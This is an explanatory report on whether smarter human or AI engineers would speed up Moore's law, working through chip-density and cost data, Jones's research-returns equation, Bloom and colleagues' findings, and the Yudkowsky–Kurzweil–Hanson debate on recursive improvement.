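# Would smarter engineers speed up Moore's law, and how soon?

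## What is Moore's law, and whose work sustains it?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a chip is a small piece of silicon that holds a great many of them, wired into circuits. The law is named after Gordon Moore, an American chemist who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. The doubling has continued because chip engineers keep finding ways to make transistors smaller and pack them more tightly, not because physics requires it. Chip engineers here include the people who design circuits, those who work out how to manufacture them, and researchers at the firms that supply machines and materials.

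If the doubling depends on what these people can think of, smarter people might speed it up. Whether they would, by how much and how soon matters to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because AI progress depends heavily on computing power and AI systems may eventually do some of the engineering.

### What Moore observed

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) starts from the cost per component. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. But a more complex circuit has more chances for a defect, so the yield (the share of chips made that work) falls, and past some point the cost per component rises again. At any time, therefore, some number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each. That number was about 50 in 1965. Moore had seen it double roughly every year and projected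 about 1,000 for 1970 and 65,000 for 1975.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke this growth down by source. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, which is sixteen doublings. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that gave less of the surface to wiring and insulation and more to working components. Cleverness was the largest of the three sources, accounting for between six and seven of the sixteen doublings. Moore thought it was nearly used up, with at most another factor of four to come, so he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980.

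Making larger chips and finer lines also took thought. Moore expected defects to keep falling for as long as the savings justified the effort. Engineers kept finding clever improvements after the 1970s. In *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*, Friedman and Hanbicki (2021) credit new materials, transistor shapes and circuit arrangements with repeatedly postponing the end of the trend.

A two-year doubling can be written as a growth rate in two ways. Something that grows continuously at a rate g is e^(gT) times as large after T years. Setting e^(2g) = 2 gives g = ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses this rate, 35% a year, in its study of research and Moore's law. Comparing one year with the next gives a larger number for the same growth, √2 − 1 or about 41%, because growth compounds within the year. Statistics on AI chips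 usually give year-on-year growth, so 41% is the right number to compare them with.

### Density, cost and power

Most buyers care about how much computing they get for their money and, increasingly, for their electricity, rather than about transistors themselves. Transistor density, computing per dollar and computing per watt rose together for decades but have now diverged. People still use "Moore's law" loosely for all three.

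Density depends mainly on process technology, the methods a factory uses to make transistors on silicon. Each new generation of these methods is called a node. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, labels its recent nodes N5, N3 and N2, with A14 planned for 2028. Computing per dollar has two good recent estimates. The research group Epoch AI divides the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 models from Nvidia, the leading designer of the graphics processors (GPUs) on which most AI runs, and also measures computing per watt. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gives an older estimate of computing per watt.

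| Measure | Growth, year on year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, for comparison | 41% | 2 years | |
| Transistor density, N2 (2025) to A14 (planned, 2028) | about 6% | about 11 years | calculated from TSMC's figures |
| Computing per dollar, AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Computing per dollar, Nvidia datacenter GPUs 2007–2025 | 41% | 2 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
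| Computing per watt, Nvidia's top GPU of each year, 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Computing per watt, leading AI chips | 40% | 2 years | Rahman |

The density figure is low. It rests on the roadmap described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), in which TSMC promises chips about 1.2 times as dense as N2 after three years. Doubling every two years would give 2.8 times. The previous step was also small. TSMC advertises N2P, a version of N2, as about 1.2 times as dense as the N3E node, whereas N3E had offered about 1.6 times the logic density of N5. The number of transistors in a product can still grow faster than density, because designers can make the product bigger. Nvidia's chips had nearly reached the largest size the printing equipment can handle, and since 2024 the company has joined separate pieces of silicon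 into one processor.

Computing per dollar still doubles every two years or less, in large part because of chip design, which means deciding what circuits a chip contains and how to lay them out. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply small grids of numbers, the main operation in AI. Together with hardware for shorter, 16-bit numbers, they raised performance on 16-bit numbers about tenfold, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Nvidia has since cut back the circuits for long, 64-bit numbers, which AI hardly needs. These changes are further examples of Moore's cleverness, and some of it works only once, because numbers can't be shortened forever.

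The dollar figures are only a rough guide to engineering progress. They use theoretical peak speeds, which many programs cannot reach because the speed at which Nvidia's chips exchange data with their memory grew by only about 23% a year, against 62% for 16-bit computing. Prices also include the seller's profit, so an engineering advance that Nvidia keeps as margin does not raise computing per dollar. Growth is also uneven. Epoch AI found that computing per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Its 49% estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

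Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. A good part of that growth comes from higher spending on chips, not from improvements in the chips themselves.

### From research to a working chip

A new generation of chips starts with research into transistor shapes, materials and machines. Some of this happens at equipment makers such as the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. ASML's engineers work on optics, light sources and mechanical precision. Bloom and colleagues therefore include 11 equipment manufacturers, as well as 30 chip firms, when they count the research that sustains Moore's law.

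Process development turns this research into a recipe. Engineers at the company that runs the fab, or chip factory, decide the order in which to deposit, print and etch the layers, and they test the result for years. TSMC was already reporting good yields on A14 in September 2025, about three years before planned production, according to TechSpot. Clever engineering at this stage can sometimes substitute for better equipment. Intel intends to use ASML's newest and very expensive type of machine from 2027 or 2028, while TSMC has no plans to use it on any node through 2029. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, credits the company's researchers with finding ways to keep shrinking transistors without it, Tom's Hardware reports.

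The fab then publishes design rules, such as how close together two wires may run. Design houses such as Nvidia and Apple, which own no leading-edge fabs, work within these rules. Their engineers decide what the chip should compute, how data moves through it and what to leave out. They buy some circuits ready-made from other firms. They also depend on software from suppliers such as Synopsys and Cadence to place and connect billions of transistors and check the result for errors. The people who write that software work more on algorithms than on silicon.

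These groups can't make progress independently. Designers need new software, new ready-made circuits and new methods to get the full benefit of A14. A13, planned for a year later, is a 3% shrink of A14 in each direction. Customers can move an existing design to it with little rework, but they gain only about 6% in density. TSMC also tunes process and design together, and expects 2–3% more logic density from doing so on one late version of N2. A brilliant process engineer would achieve less without matching work at the software supplier.

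Tape-out is when the design house sends its finished design to the fab. The fab makes masks, the stencils for printing each layer, and from then on mistakes are slow and expensive to correct. Production starts when customers are ready, which may be after the process itself is ready. Zhang said TSMC's A16 node would be ready in 2026 but volume production would begin in 2027, because the timing depended on customers' products.

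Even then, engineers still have problems to solve, because a new process spoils many chips. Fab engineers trace defects to particular machines and steps and remove them one at a time. Moore argued in 1965 that no law of nature prevented perfect yields and that "only the engineering effort is needed." Designers help by including spare parts. Nvidia's H100 generation uses a chip with 18,432 small processing units, but the company sells it with 16,896 or 14,592 of them switched on. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to this practice, which lets a fab disable faulty units and sell a chip it would otherwise scrap.

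### Four ways to get more thinking

At each of these steps, a company could get more thinking done with more engineers, faster engineers, more capable engineers or better tools. People often treat these as interchangeable, and for some jobs they nearly are.

More engineers can try more ideas at the same time, but they may duplicate each other's work, and they can't do much to speed up a job in which each step depends on the one before. Engineers who think faster can speed up such a job because they get through the same chain of reasoning in less time. Longer working hours have a similar effect, at least until people tire. But faster thinking doesn't shorten the time a test wafer, the disc of silicon from which a fab cuts chips, spends in the fab.

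Ability means what an engineer achieves with the same hours and equipment. An abler engineer might choose the one experiment worth running out of ten, notice a flaw before tape-out, or find a circuit that an average colleague would not find in any amount of time. Ability is the least understood of the four, and it is the one that the effect of smarter engineers depends on.

Better tools let the same person do more. In 1965 Moore wondered whether "newly devised design automation procedures" could turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit without special engineering, and today no one could lay out an advanced chip by hand. AI blurs the line between tools and engineers, because a program that designs circuits is a tool, but a thousand copies of it running through the night are a lot like extra, fast engineers.

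The usual statistics don't separate the four either. Economists measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, and research productivity by dividing the technology's growth rate by that effort. As Bloom and colleagues explain, this counts a well-paid researcher as more than one unit of effort, so differences in ability enter through pay. But if all graduates became abler, and wages and research budgets rose in step, measured effort would not change. The whole gain would appear as higher research productivity, indistinguishable from the effect of a better tool or a run of luck.

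### A higher level or faster growth

Suppose chip engineers do become more capable, once, and stay that way. Chips might then improve faster forever, or they might move ahead of their old path and go on improving at the old speed. The economist Charles Jones uses an equation that separates the two cases. In a simple form, from Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, it reads:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

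Here A is the level of the technology, such as transistor density, and R is the amount of research. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the technology advances. If β were zero, a permanent increase in research would permanently raise the growth rate. With β above zero, research has to keep increasing to hold growth steady, as it has for Moore's law. Jones puts β for chips at about 0.2.

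Suppose λ = 1, research effort keeps growing as before, and every researcher becomes 10% more effective overnight. Growth in density jumps from 35% to 38.5% a year, but the extra growth wears off because engineers reach the harder problems sooner. After ten years about half of it is left, and chips are about eight months ahead of where they would have been. That lead gradually approaches sixteen months as growth returns to 35%. Economists call this a level effect, but it is less abrupt than the name suggests, since the temporary boost lasts for decades when β is this small.

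The growth rate would rise lastingly only if ability itself rose faster year after year, and Jones doubts that education can do this. Twenty years of schooling makes each researcher more productive, but only by a fixed amount. A long series of such gains can still look like a lasting rise in the growth rate. Jones (2002) argued that decades of rising skills and a growing share of people in research had kept economic growth above its long-run rate, and that neither could go on rising forever. Design tools may be able to keep improving for longer, since they run on the chips they help to improve.

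## Why might smarter engineers speed it up, and why might they not?

Jones's equation assumes that more effective research makes chips improve faster. People who extrapolate Moore's law sometimes assume instead that the doubling time is a fact about technology and will hold no matter who does the engineering.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, encountered this view in 2001 when he met Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who forecasts technology by extending long-run trends. Kurzweil had a graph on which a $1,000 computer became as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, and then a billion times, all at the pace of Moore's law. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same once minds with a billion times our computing power could work on chips. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) reports that Kurzweil said such minds were exactly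 what would allow the trend to continue. He then seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the minds' abilities, which would leave the doubling time unchanged. Kurzweil was speaking off the cuff, and Yudkowsky doesn't treat the reply as Kurzweil's settled position.

Yudkowsky thinks the pace "should be a function of the engineers," because chips improve when people invent, test and build things. As an extreme case, he considers minds that think a million times as fast as ours. Physics seems to allow this, since nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Such a mind would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. He thinks it would be odd if minds that fast still took 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

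I find no good answer to this on behalf of the calendar.

 

However, we can infer little from this example about how large the speedup would be. Even very fast minds would have to wait for test wafers to come out of the fab, and the example doesn't show what engineers 10% better than today's would achieve.

### The difficulty curve

The disagreement turns on what Yudkowsky calls the difficulty curve, which is how much knowledge and manufacturing skill each further improvement in chips demands. Nobody observes this curve directly. The record of Moore's law shows only how fast engineers made the improvements, which tells us little about how difficult they were unless we also know how much ability and effort the engineers applied.

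*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) offers two hypotheses. Chips might improve exponentially with the number of orbits Mars has made around the sun, or with the time researchers have spent thinking and experimenting. As long as human brains run at a constant speed, both fit the record equally well. Our only reason to prefer the second is our knowledge of what causes what.

According to Jones's equation, if density grows at a steady 35% a year, R^λ and A^β must have risen in proportion, but they could have risen slowly or quickly. The problems may have become only slightly harder while research effort barely grew, or they may have become much harder while companies assigned enormous numbers of people to them. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a separate record of research effort, which economists have since assembled.

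When effort and density both grow steadily, we could determine only the ratio of β to λ, even from a perfect record. A β of 0.2 and a λ of 1 would fit as well as a β of 0.1 and a λ of 0.5. Yet doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate in the first case and raise it by only 41% in the second.

Progress could also have looked steady even if some problems were harder than others. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to deliver what the industry expected, spending more when the problems got harder. He notes that someone at Intel would have had to make those decisions, but he saw no easy way to check whether this happened.

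### Researchers who run on their own chips

To see how much depends on the curve, suppose the engineers are computer programs, such as detailed simulations of human brains, running on the chips they design. The engineers get no cleverer, but when chips double in speed, they think twice as fast.

Yudkowsky takes computing speed, rather than transistor count, to double every 18 months. The engineers' first doubling takes 18 months. After that they can do 18 months of work in nine, then in 4.5, and so on:

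18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

On this reckoning they complete infinitely many doublings in three years.

The sum assumes that the engineers wait for each doubling to finish before they move to faster chips. Suppose they upgrade continuously instead. Let x be the months of research they have lived through and t the months on the calendar. Chip speed is e^(kx), with k = ln 2 ÷ 18, or about 0.0385, so that it doubles with every 18 months of research. Since the engineers live through time at the speed of their chips,

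x′ = e^(kx)

In the solution, chip speed is 1 ÷ (1 − kt), which reaches infinity when t = 1 ÷ k, or about 26 months. The doublings take 13 months, 6.5 months, 3.25 months and so on. If the calculation uses Moore's two-year doubling time instead of 18 months, the discrete version reaches infinity after 48 months and the continuous one after about 35.

The infinity depends on several assumptions. The research curve has to stay exponential forever, with no physical limits. The engineers have to speed up as much as their chips do and get each improvement immediately. Everything else they depend on has to speed up with them. In the 2008 version, Yudkowsky assumes that the whole economy runs on the chips and that the researchers get ever faster robots and instruments.

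Physical limits would rule out the infinity but not the speedup. Yudkowsky imagines chips stagnating for ten years of research time before somebody finds a way forward. If the engineers are by then running 64 times as fast as humans, that is about two calendar months.

The assumption about everything else matters more. Suppose nine of the 18 months in each doubling are spent waiting for experiments and new machines, and this wait can't be shortened. Even infinitely fast engineers could then only cut the doubling time to nine months. Skeptics of rapid AI progress make a similar argument today. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes researchers who expect hardware research and production to hold back AI progress, and examines whether AI could improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips.

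Rising difficulty turns out to matter less than one might expect. If the researchers' output rises in proportion to the technology A, Jones's equation (with λ = 1 and A starting at 1) becomes

growth rate of A = 35% × A^(1−β)

The table shows what would happen for different values of β if the number of researchers stayed constant from then on. It also shows how fast human research effort would have had to grow in the past to sustain Moore's law.

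| β | Past growth in effort needed for Moore's law | Result when researchers speed up with their chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | infinity after about 2.9 years |
| 0.2 | 7% a year | infinity after about 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 17% a year | infinity after about 6 years |
| 1 | 35% a year | growth stays at 35% a year |
| 2 | 69% a year | growth slows down |

Kurzweil's suggestion corresponds to a β of 1. For that to have been true all along, research effort would have had to grow as fast as the chips improved, and it plainly didn't. Yudkowsky cites Carl Shulman, another writer on AI, who pointed out that Intel does not employ the 343 million people such growth would have required. If β is 0.2, Jones's value, rising difficulty delays the infinity by only about nine months.

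Kurzweil could still be right about the future if the curve gets steeper. Yudkowsky says it would be a "miraculous irregularity" if chips became much harder to improve just as AI started doing the research. But the two could coincide by chance, since TSMC's roadmap already has transistor density growing far more slowly than Moore's law, for reasons unrelated to AI designers.

### Solomonoff and Moravec

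The idea of folding Moore's law back on itself is older than Yudkowsky's version. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, worked it out with numbers of researchers in place of speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts at the point where machines can do a computer scientist's job. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

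c′ = Rx  and  (ln x)′ = Ac

where A is now a constant, not Jones's level of technology. The first equation describes buying more machine researchers as they get cheaper. The second makes the pace of Moore's law, in its computing-per-dollar form, proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff sets A at ln 2 ÷ 4, so that a community of the original size doubles computing per dollar every four years and a community twice as large does it in two.

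Combining the equations gives c′ = A(c² − 1) ÷ 2 + R. The squared term makes c reach infinity in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.62 years if a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1). It takes 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth. (Solving the equation again gives figures about a tenth of a year lower, which doesn't materially change the result.) Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

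Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean the equations stop being valid nearby. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold before the equations failed.

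In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how fragile the infinity was. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and set V = e^W, reasoning that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. A better sorting algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a better processor layout might double the computation from the same circuits, and a better circuit design might let twice as many circuits fit in the same space. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add to it at a rate proportional to V, the result is x′ = e^(kx) again, up to the choice of units.

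Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. Growth still reached infinity in a finite time when V grew only as the square of W, but it became ordinary exponential growth when V was proportional to W. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) later showed that, for the equation x′ = x^a, any exponent above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time. Exponents closer to 1 only take longer to get there, with 1.1 taking ten times as long as 2.

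This sharp boundary is a reason for caution. Exponents of 0.99 and 1.01 give nearly the same growth for a long time, and no realistic data could distinguish them, yet only the second reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares about a dozen such models and finds that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce explosive growth. He recommends judging a model by how well it fits past and present growth, and treating its infinity as a sign that something outside the model will take over before then. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities and is still useful.

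### Measured trends or hidden causes

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, objected to the method. Difficulty and accumulated knowledge are quantities that Yudkowsky had introduced to explain a trend, and nobody had measured them. Hanson wrote that it is "way too easy" to invent new abstractions, and that one should test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. He took his own mostly from the economics of growth, as he says in a comment on Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*

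Hanson preferred to predict from what had happened in broadly similar cases, which psychologists call taking the outside view. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture this year's errands in detail. For machine intelligence, Hanson looked to the rises of farming and industry, after which the world economy grew far faster. He expected another such jump, to an economy that doubles every week to month.

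Yudkowsky answered with an argument from economics. In the 1970s Robert Lucas pointed out that the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment held only while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank changed its policy, businesses and workers changed their expectations, and the trade-off no longer held. To predict what a new policy will do, economists have to model what causes the trend. Moore's law held while humans of roughly constant ability designed the chips, so we can't predict from it alone what other designers would achieve.

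He also complained that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of similar cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and a participant in an online discussion chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave plenty of room for error.

Lucas and Hanson disagree less than they seem to about modest gains in ability. Lucas's argument is a reason to look for the relationship between research and progress, and Hanson's is a reason to insist on measuring it, which economists can do at least roughly for human engineers. Hanson's warning applies fully to designers far outside the human range, for whom even a well-measured relationship might not hold.

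### Is the feedback already in the trend?

Chip engineers have always used computers, which improve every year. Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky's, argued that Moore's law therefore already includes the feedback from each generation of chips helping engineers produce the next, and that the steady doubling is the result. If he is right, the trend already depends on engineers' tools improving, so further improvement is no reason to expect faster doubling.

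*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (Kurzweil, 2005) models this mathematically, making computing power proportional to knowledge and the growth of knowledge proportional to computing power. Computing power then grows exponentially with a constant doubling time, even though computers help to build computers. Kurzweil gets faster growth by adding either resources that themselves grow exponentially or a network effect that makes knowledge more productive as it accumulates. He also considers the explosive equation, in which knowledge becomes infinite, but finds this hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

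In reply to Tyler, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 having to use computers from 1998, or receiving computers from 2018, sealed so that the engineers couldn't learn how they worked. If better computers greatly sped up chip progress, Moore's law would slow sharply in the first case and accelerate sharply in the second. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to 19 with the older computers, or to 17 with the newer ones. The effect would be much larger for researchers who ran on the chips they designed, because chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

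Yudkowsky said he was only guessing, and a commenter disputed his guess. The commenter argued that engineers have to simulate a chip before they make it, and that the computers of 1998 could not have simulated the designs of 2008. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines at an affordable cost, but he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

The objection is partly right, and it affects how to interpret β. If better computers have been raising engineers' output all along, the underlying problems have been getting harder faster than a β of 0.2 suggests, because the tools have offset some of the difficulty. Improving tools at the usual rate would then not speed up the trend, but a gain in engineers' ability beyond what the trend already includes still would. Similarly, where rising levels of education helped sustain Moore's law, a continued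 rise would only help sustain it further.

### Diminishing returns

In 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten raised another doubt on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy: if designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially better designers will produce only steadily better designs. The computing power available for chess grew exponentially for more than 30 years, and chess algorithms improved at a similar rate, but computers' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line. Felten also gives the example of a machine whose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Over a time T, its intelligence grows roughly as T × log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. He thinks returns of this kind are very plausible, and that those who predict an intelligence explosion bear the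 burden of proof.

The chess result depends partly on the choice of scale. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. So when Elo rises linearly, the odds of winning rise exponentially. Nobody knows which scale, if either, corresponds to skill at designing chips.

Chips have not behaved like chess ratings. With β at 0.2, 7% annual growth in research effort was enough for density to grow by 35% a year. Felten's doubt applies more strongly to the other half of the loop, the step from better chips to better designers. Faster chips might make AI designers only slightly more capable, in which case the loop would be weak even if more capable designers improved chips quickly.

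Suppose we change the earlier calculation so that each doubling of chip performance adds a fixed amount to the researchers' output, equal to what they produced at the start, instead of doubling it. With β at 0.2 and a constant number of researchers, the growth rate rises to about three times its starting level after six doublings, then falls back to that level by about the 23rd. The amount added per doubling is an arbitrary choice, but the calculation shows that returns can diminish enough to rule out an explosion and still allow a long period of faster progress.

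### More, faster, larger or better minds

So far the engineers in these models have become faster or more numerous, but no smarter. Yudkowsky considers this a serious omission. He used faster minds as an example because they are easier to imagine, and he no longer expects Moore's law to matter much to an AI's rapid self-improvement. He argues that an AI could rewrite its own software or run on more existing computers without waiting years for new chips.

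If someone could spend a given amount of computing power on more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones, Yudkowsky ranks the returns like this:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

He puts speed above quantity because some work has to happen in order. One fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by switching between their tasks, but the reverse isn't always possible. He points out that Intel hasn't doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. That is weak evidence, since doubling the staff would be expensive, and Shulman suggested that Intel may also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

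Yudkowsky illustrates the limits of quantity with a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a team drawn from the public. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov still won, after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had read the team's online discussions during the game, and added that this substantially weakened the evidence.

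He admits to knowing little about how brain size affects intelligence. Brain volume and measured intelligence correlate at about 0.3 in humans, but childhood nutrition or disease could affect both. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, though he attributes most of the difference in ability to how the brains work. Solomonoff had a similar intuition about size, also without data. He thought that a machine with n times the capacity would produce far more than n times the science, because its parts could share ideas more fully than people can by talking.

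The case for quality relies largely on the observation that no number of chimpanzees could replace a human researcher. Chess programs provide more measurable evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700, by Yudkowsky's figures, and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 with roughly a fifth of that computing power, so in chess, at least, better methods mattered more than better hardware.

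Yudkowsky presents the ranking as an informal impression and admits to "considerable handwaving" over part of it. Its most important claim for chip companies is also the hardest to apply, because it relies on a comparison between species. A human can do things that a thousand chimpanzees can't, but that difference in ability is too large to show whether a company would gain more from engineers who are 10% more capable or from 10% more engineers.

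## How much progress has extra research effort bought?

We can't use comparisons between species to work out what engineers 10% better than today's would achieve, but records of research spending are more informative. The main record for chips comes from a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues in the *American Economic Review*. They tested whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate, as many theories of economic growth assume. They found that this wasn't true for chips. Research effort rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while density kept doubling about every two years.

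Research effort doubled only about four times over those 43 years, while density doubled more than 21 times. If research caused the progress, each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of density, which is a large gain.

### Counting researchers by what they cost

Nobody kept a head count of the world's chip engineers, so Bloom and colleagues start from the research and development (R&D) budgets of their 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers. They include once-important companies such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor because leaving them out would understate early effort. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971.

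They then divide each year's spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. A lab that spends $10 million in a year when such men earn $20,000 counts as 500 researchers. This is the number of people the budget could have hired, not the number who worked there, since the money also pays for machines, materials and test wafers. Dividing by wages matters because skilled pay rises as the economy grows, so a lab needs a bigger budget each year to keep the same staff.

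By this measure, effort grew about 6.7% a year. Research productivity, the growth in density per unit of effort, fell at about the same rate, which Bloom and colleagues put at 6.8% a year, and so halved about every ten years. The rise in effort and the fall in productivity are one finding, because the calculation assumes that density grew by 35% every year, so productivity has to fall as fast as effort rises.

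The finding would hold even if the measure of progress underestimated growth by a percentage point or two each year. If research had stayed as productive as it was in 1971, 18 times the effort would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and density in 2014 would have been doubling about every 40 days.

As a check, the published version replaces density with growth in total factor productivity in American semiconductor manufacturing, which is the growth in output that doesn't come from extra labour, equipment and materials. Research productivity still falls by a factor of between 5 and 13 from 1975 to 2011, depending on which R&D Bloom and colleagues include.

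### From the record to a returns parameter

The full version of Jones's equation is

A′/A = θ S^λ A^(−β)

S is research effort (R in the simpler version), and θ is a constant that sets the scale. As before, λ accounts for duplicated work and β for problems getting harder.

If the growth rate is constant, S^λ must grow as fast as A^β. Since the growth rate of a power is the exponent times the growth rate of the thing itself, λ times the growth of S equals β times the growth of A. So

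r = λ/β = growth of A ÷ growth of S = 35% ÷ 6.7% ≈ 5

The ratio r, called the returns parameter, is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. On a steady path, cumulative and yearly effort grow at the same rate, so either can be used to calculate r. When λ = 1, the self-improving researchers of the previous section reach infinity if r is above 1, so r also matters for AI designers.

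Bloom and colleagues report the same result as a β of 0.2, taking λ to be 1. That is the lowest of their main estimates. They get 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, which corresponds to an r of about 0.3, and 7.2 for one measure of corn research. Although research gets harder fairly slowly as chips improve, chips have improved so rapidly that research productivity falls faster there than in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to how quickly companies have expanded chip research, probably because nearly every industry wants better chips.

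"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" sets λ to 1 for several reasons. Its measure of research effort already gives less weight to less able recruits if they earn less. Duplication should also be less of a problem when research expands over decades than when it doubles in a single year, and economists don't agree on a better value. With λ = ¾ instead, the fall in research productivity slows to 5.1% a year and β drops to about 0.15. But r stays at about 5, because the historical record determines only the ratio of λ to β.

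Growth in research effort since 1971 accounts for roughly eight to eleven of the 21 or 22 doublings in chip density by 2014. Bloom and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their figures. If the industry had kept research effort at its 1971 level, density would have kept growing, but more slowly as the problems got harder. With λ = 1, it would have doubled about 10 times by 2014, and the chips of 2014 would have been about as dense as the real chips of 1991. With λ = ½, it would have doubled about 13 times, reaching the density of real chips from about 1998.

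### A 10% gain, worked through

In the earlier example, making researchers 10% more effective eventually gave a lead of about sixteen months, or 1.4 years. This figure follows from the returns parameter, r. When effective research effort jumps by 10% and then grows at its old rate, density eventually becomes 1.1^r times what it would otherwise have been. With r = 5, that is 1.61 times, or about 0.7 doublings, which take about 1.4 years at the pace of Moore's law.

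How quickly the lead arrives depends on λ. If g is the normal growth rate of 35%, the lead after t years is

lead = ln[1 + (1.1^λ − 1)(1 − e^(−βgt))] ÷ βg

The table gives the results of this calculation, which was done for this report and is not from Bloom and colleagues. The calculation keeps r at 5, so β is 0.2 when λ is 1 and 0.1 when λ is ½.

| Years after the gain | Growth rate (λ = 1) | Lead (λ = 1) | Lead (λ = ¾) | Lead (λ = ½) |
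|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 37.4% | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 36.7% | 8 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 20 | 35.8% | 12 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 40 | 35.2% | 15 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| Eventually | 35% | 16 months | 16 months | 16 months |

It takes about ten years to gain half the lead when λ = 1 and about twenty when λ = ½. With duplication, growth initially rises only to 36.7%, but it also falls back more slowly because β is smaller. The equation assumes that research improves chips immediately, so any delay between an idea and a product would add to these times.

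There is a simpler way to see where the 1.4 years come from. Research effort grows about 7% a year anyway. A sudden 10% gain gives the industry today the effort it would otherwise have had about 1.4 years from now, and chips gradually catch up with that head start. As a formula,

eventual lead = ln(1.1) ÷ growth rate of effort

The eventual lead in years doesn't depend on the growth rate of density or on β. It would be the same for almost any difficulty curve, as long as progress depends on the total research done so far and effort grows exponentially. The shape of the curve determines only how much better chips get in those 1.4 years. By the same formula, doubling effective effort would eventually put chips about ten years ahead.

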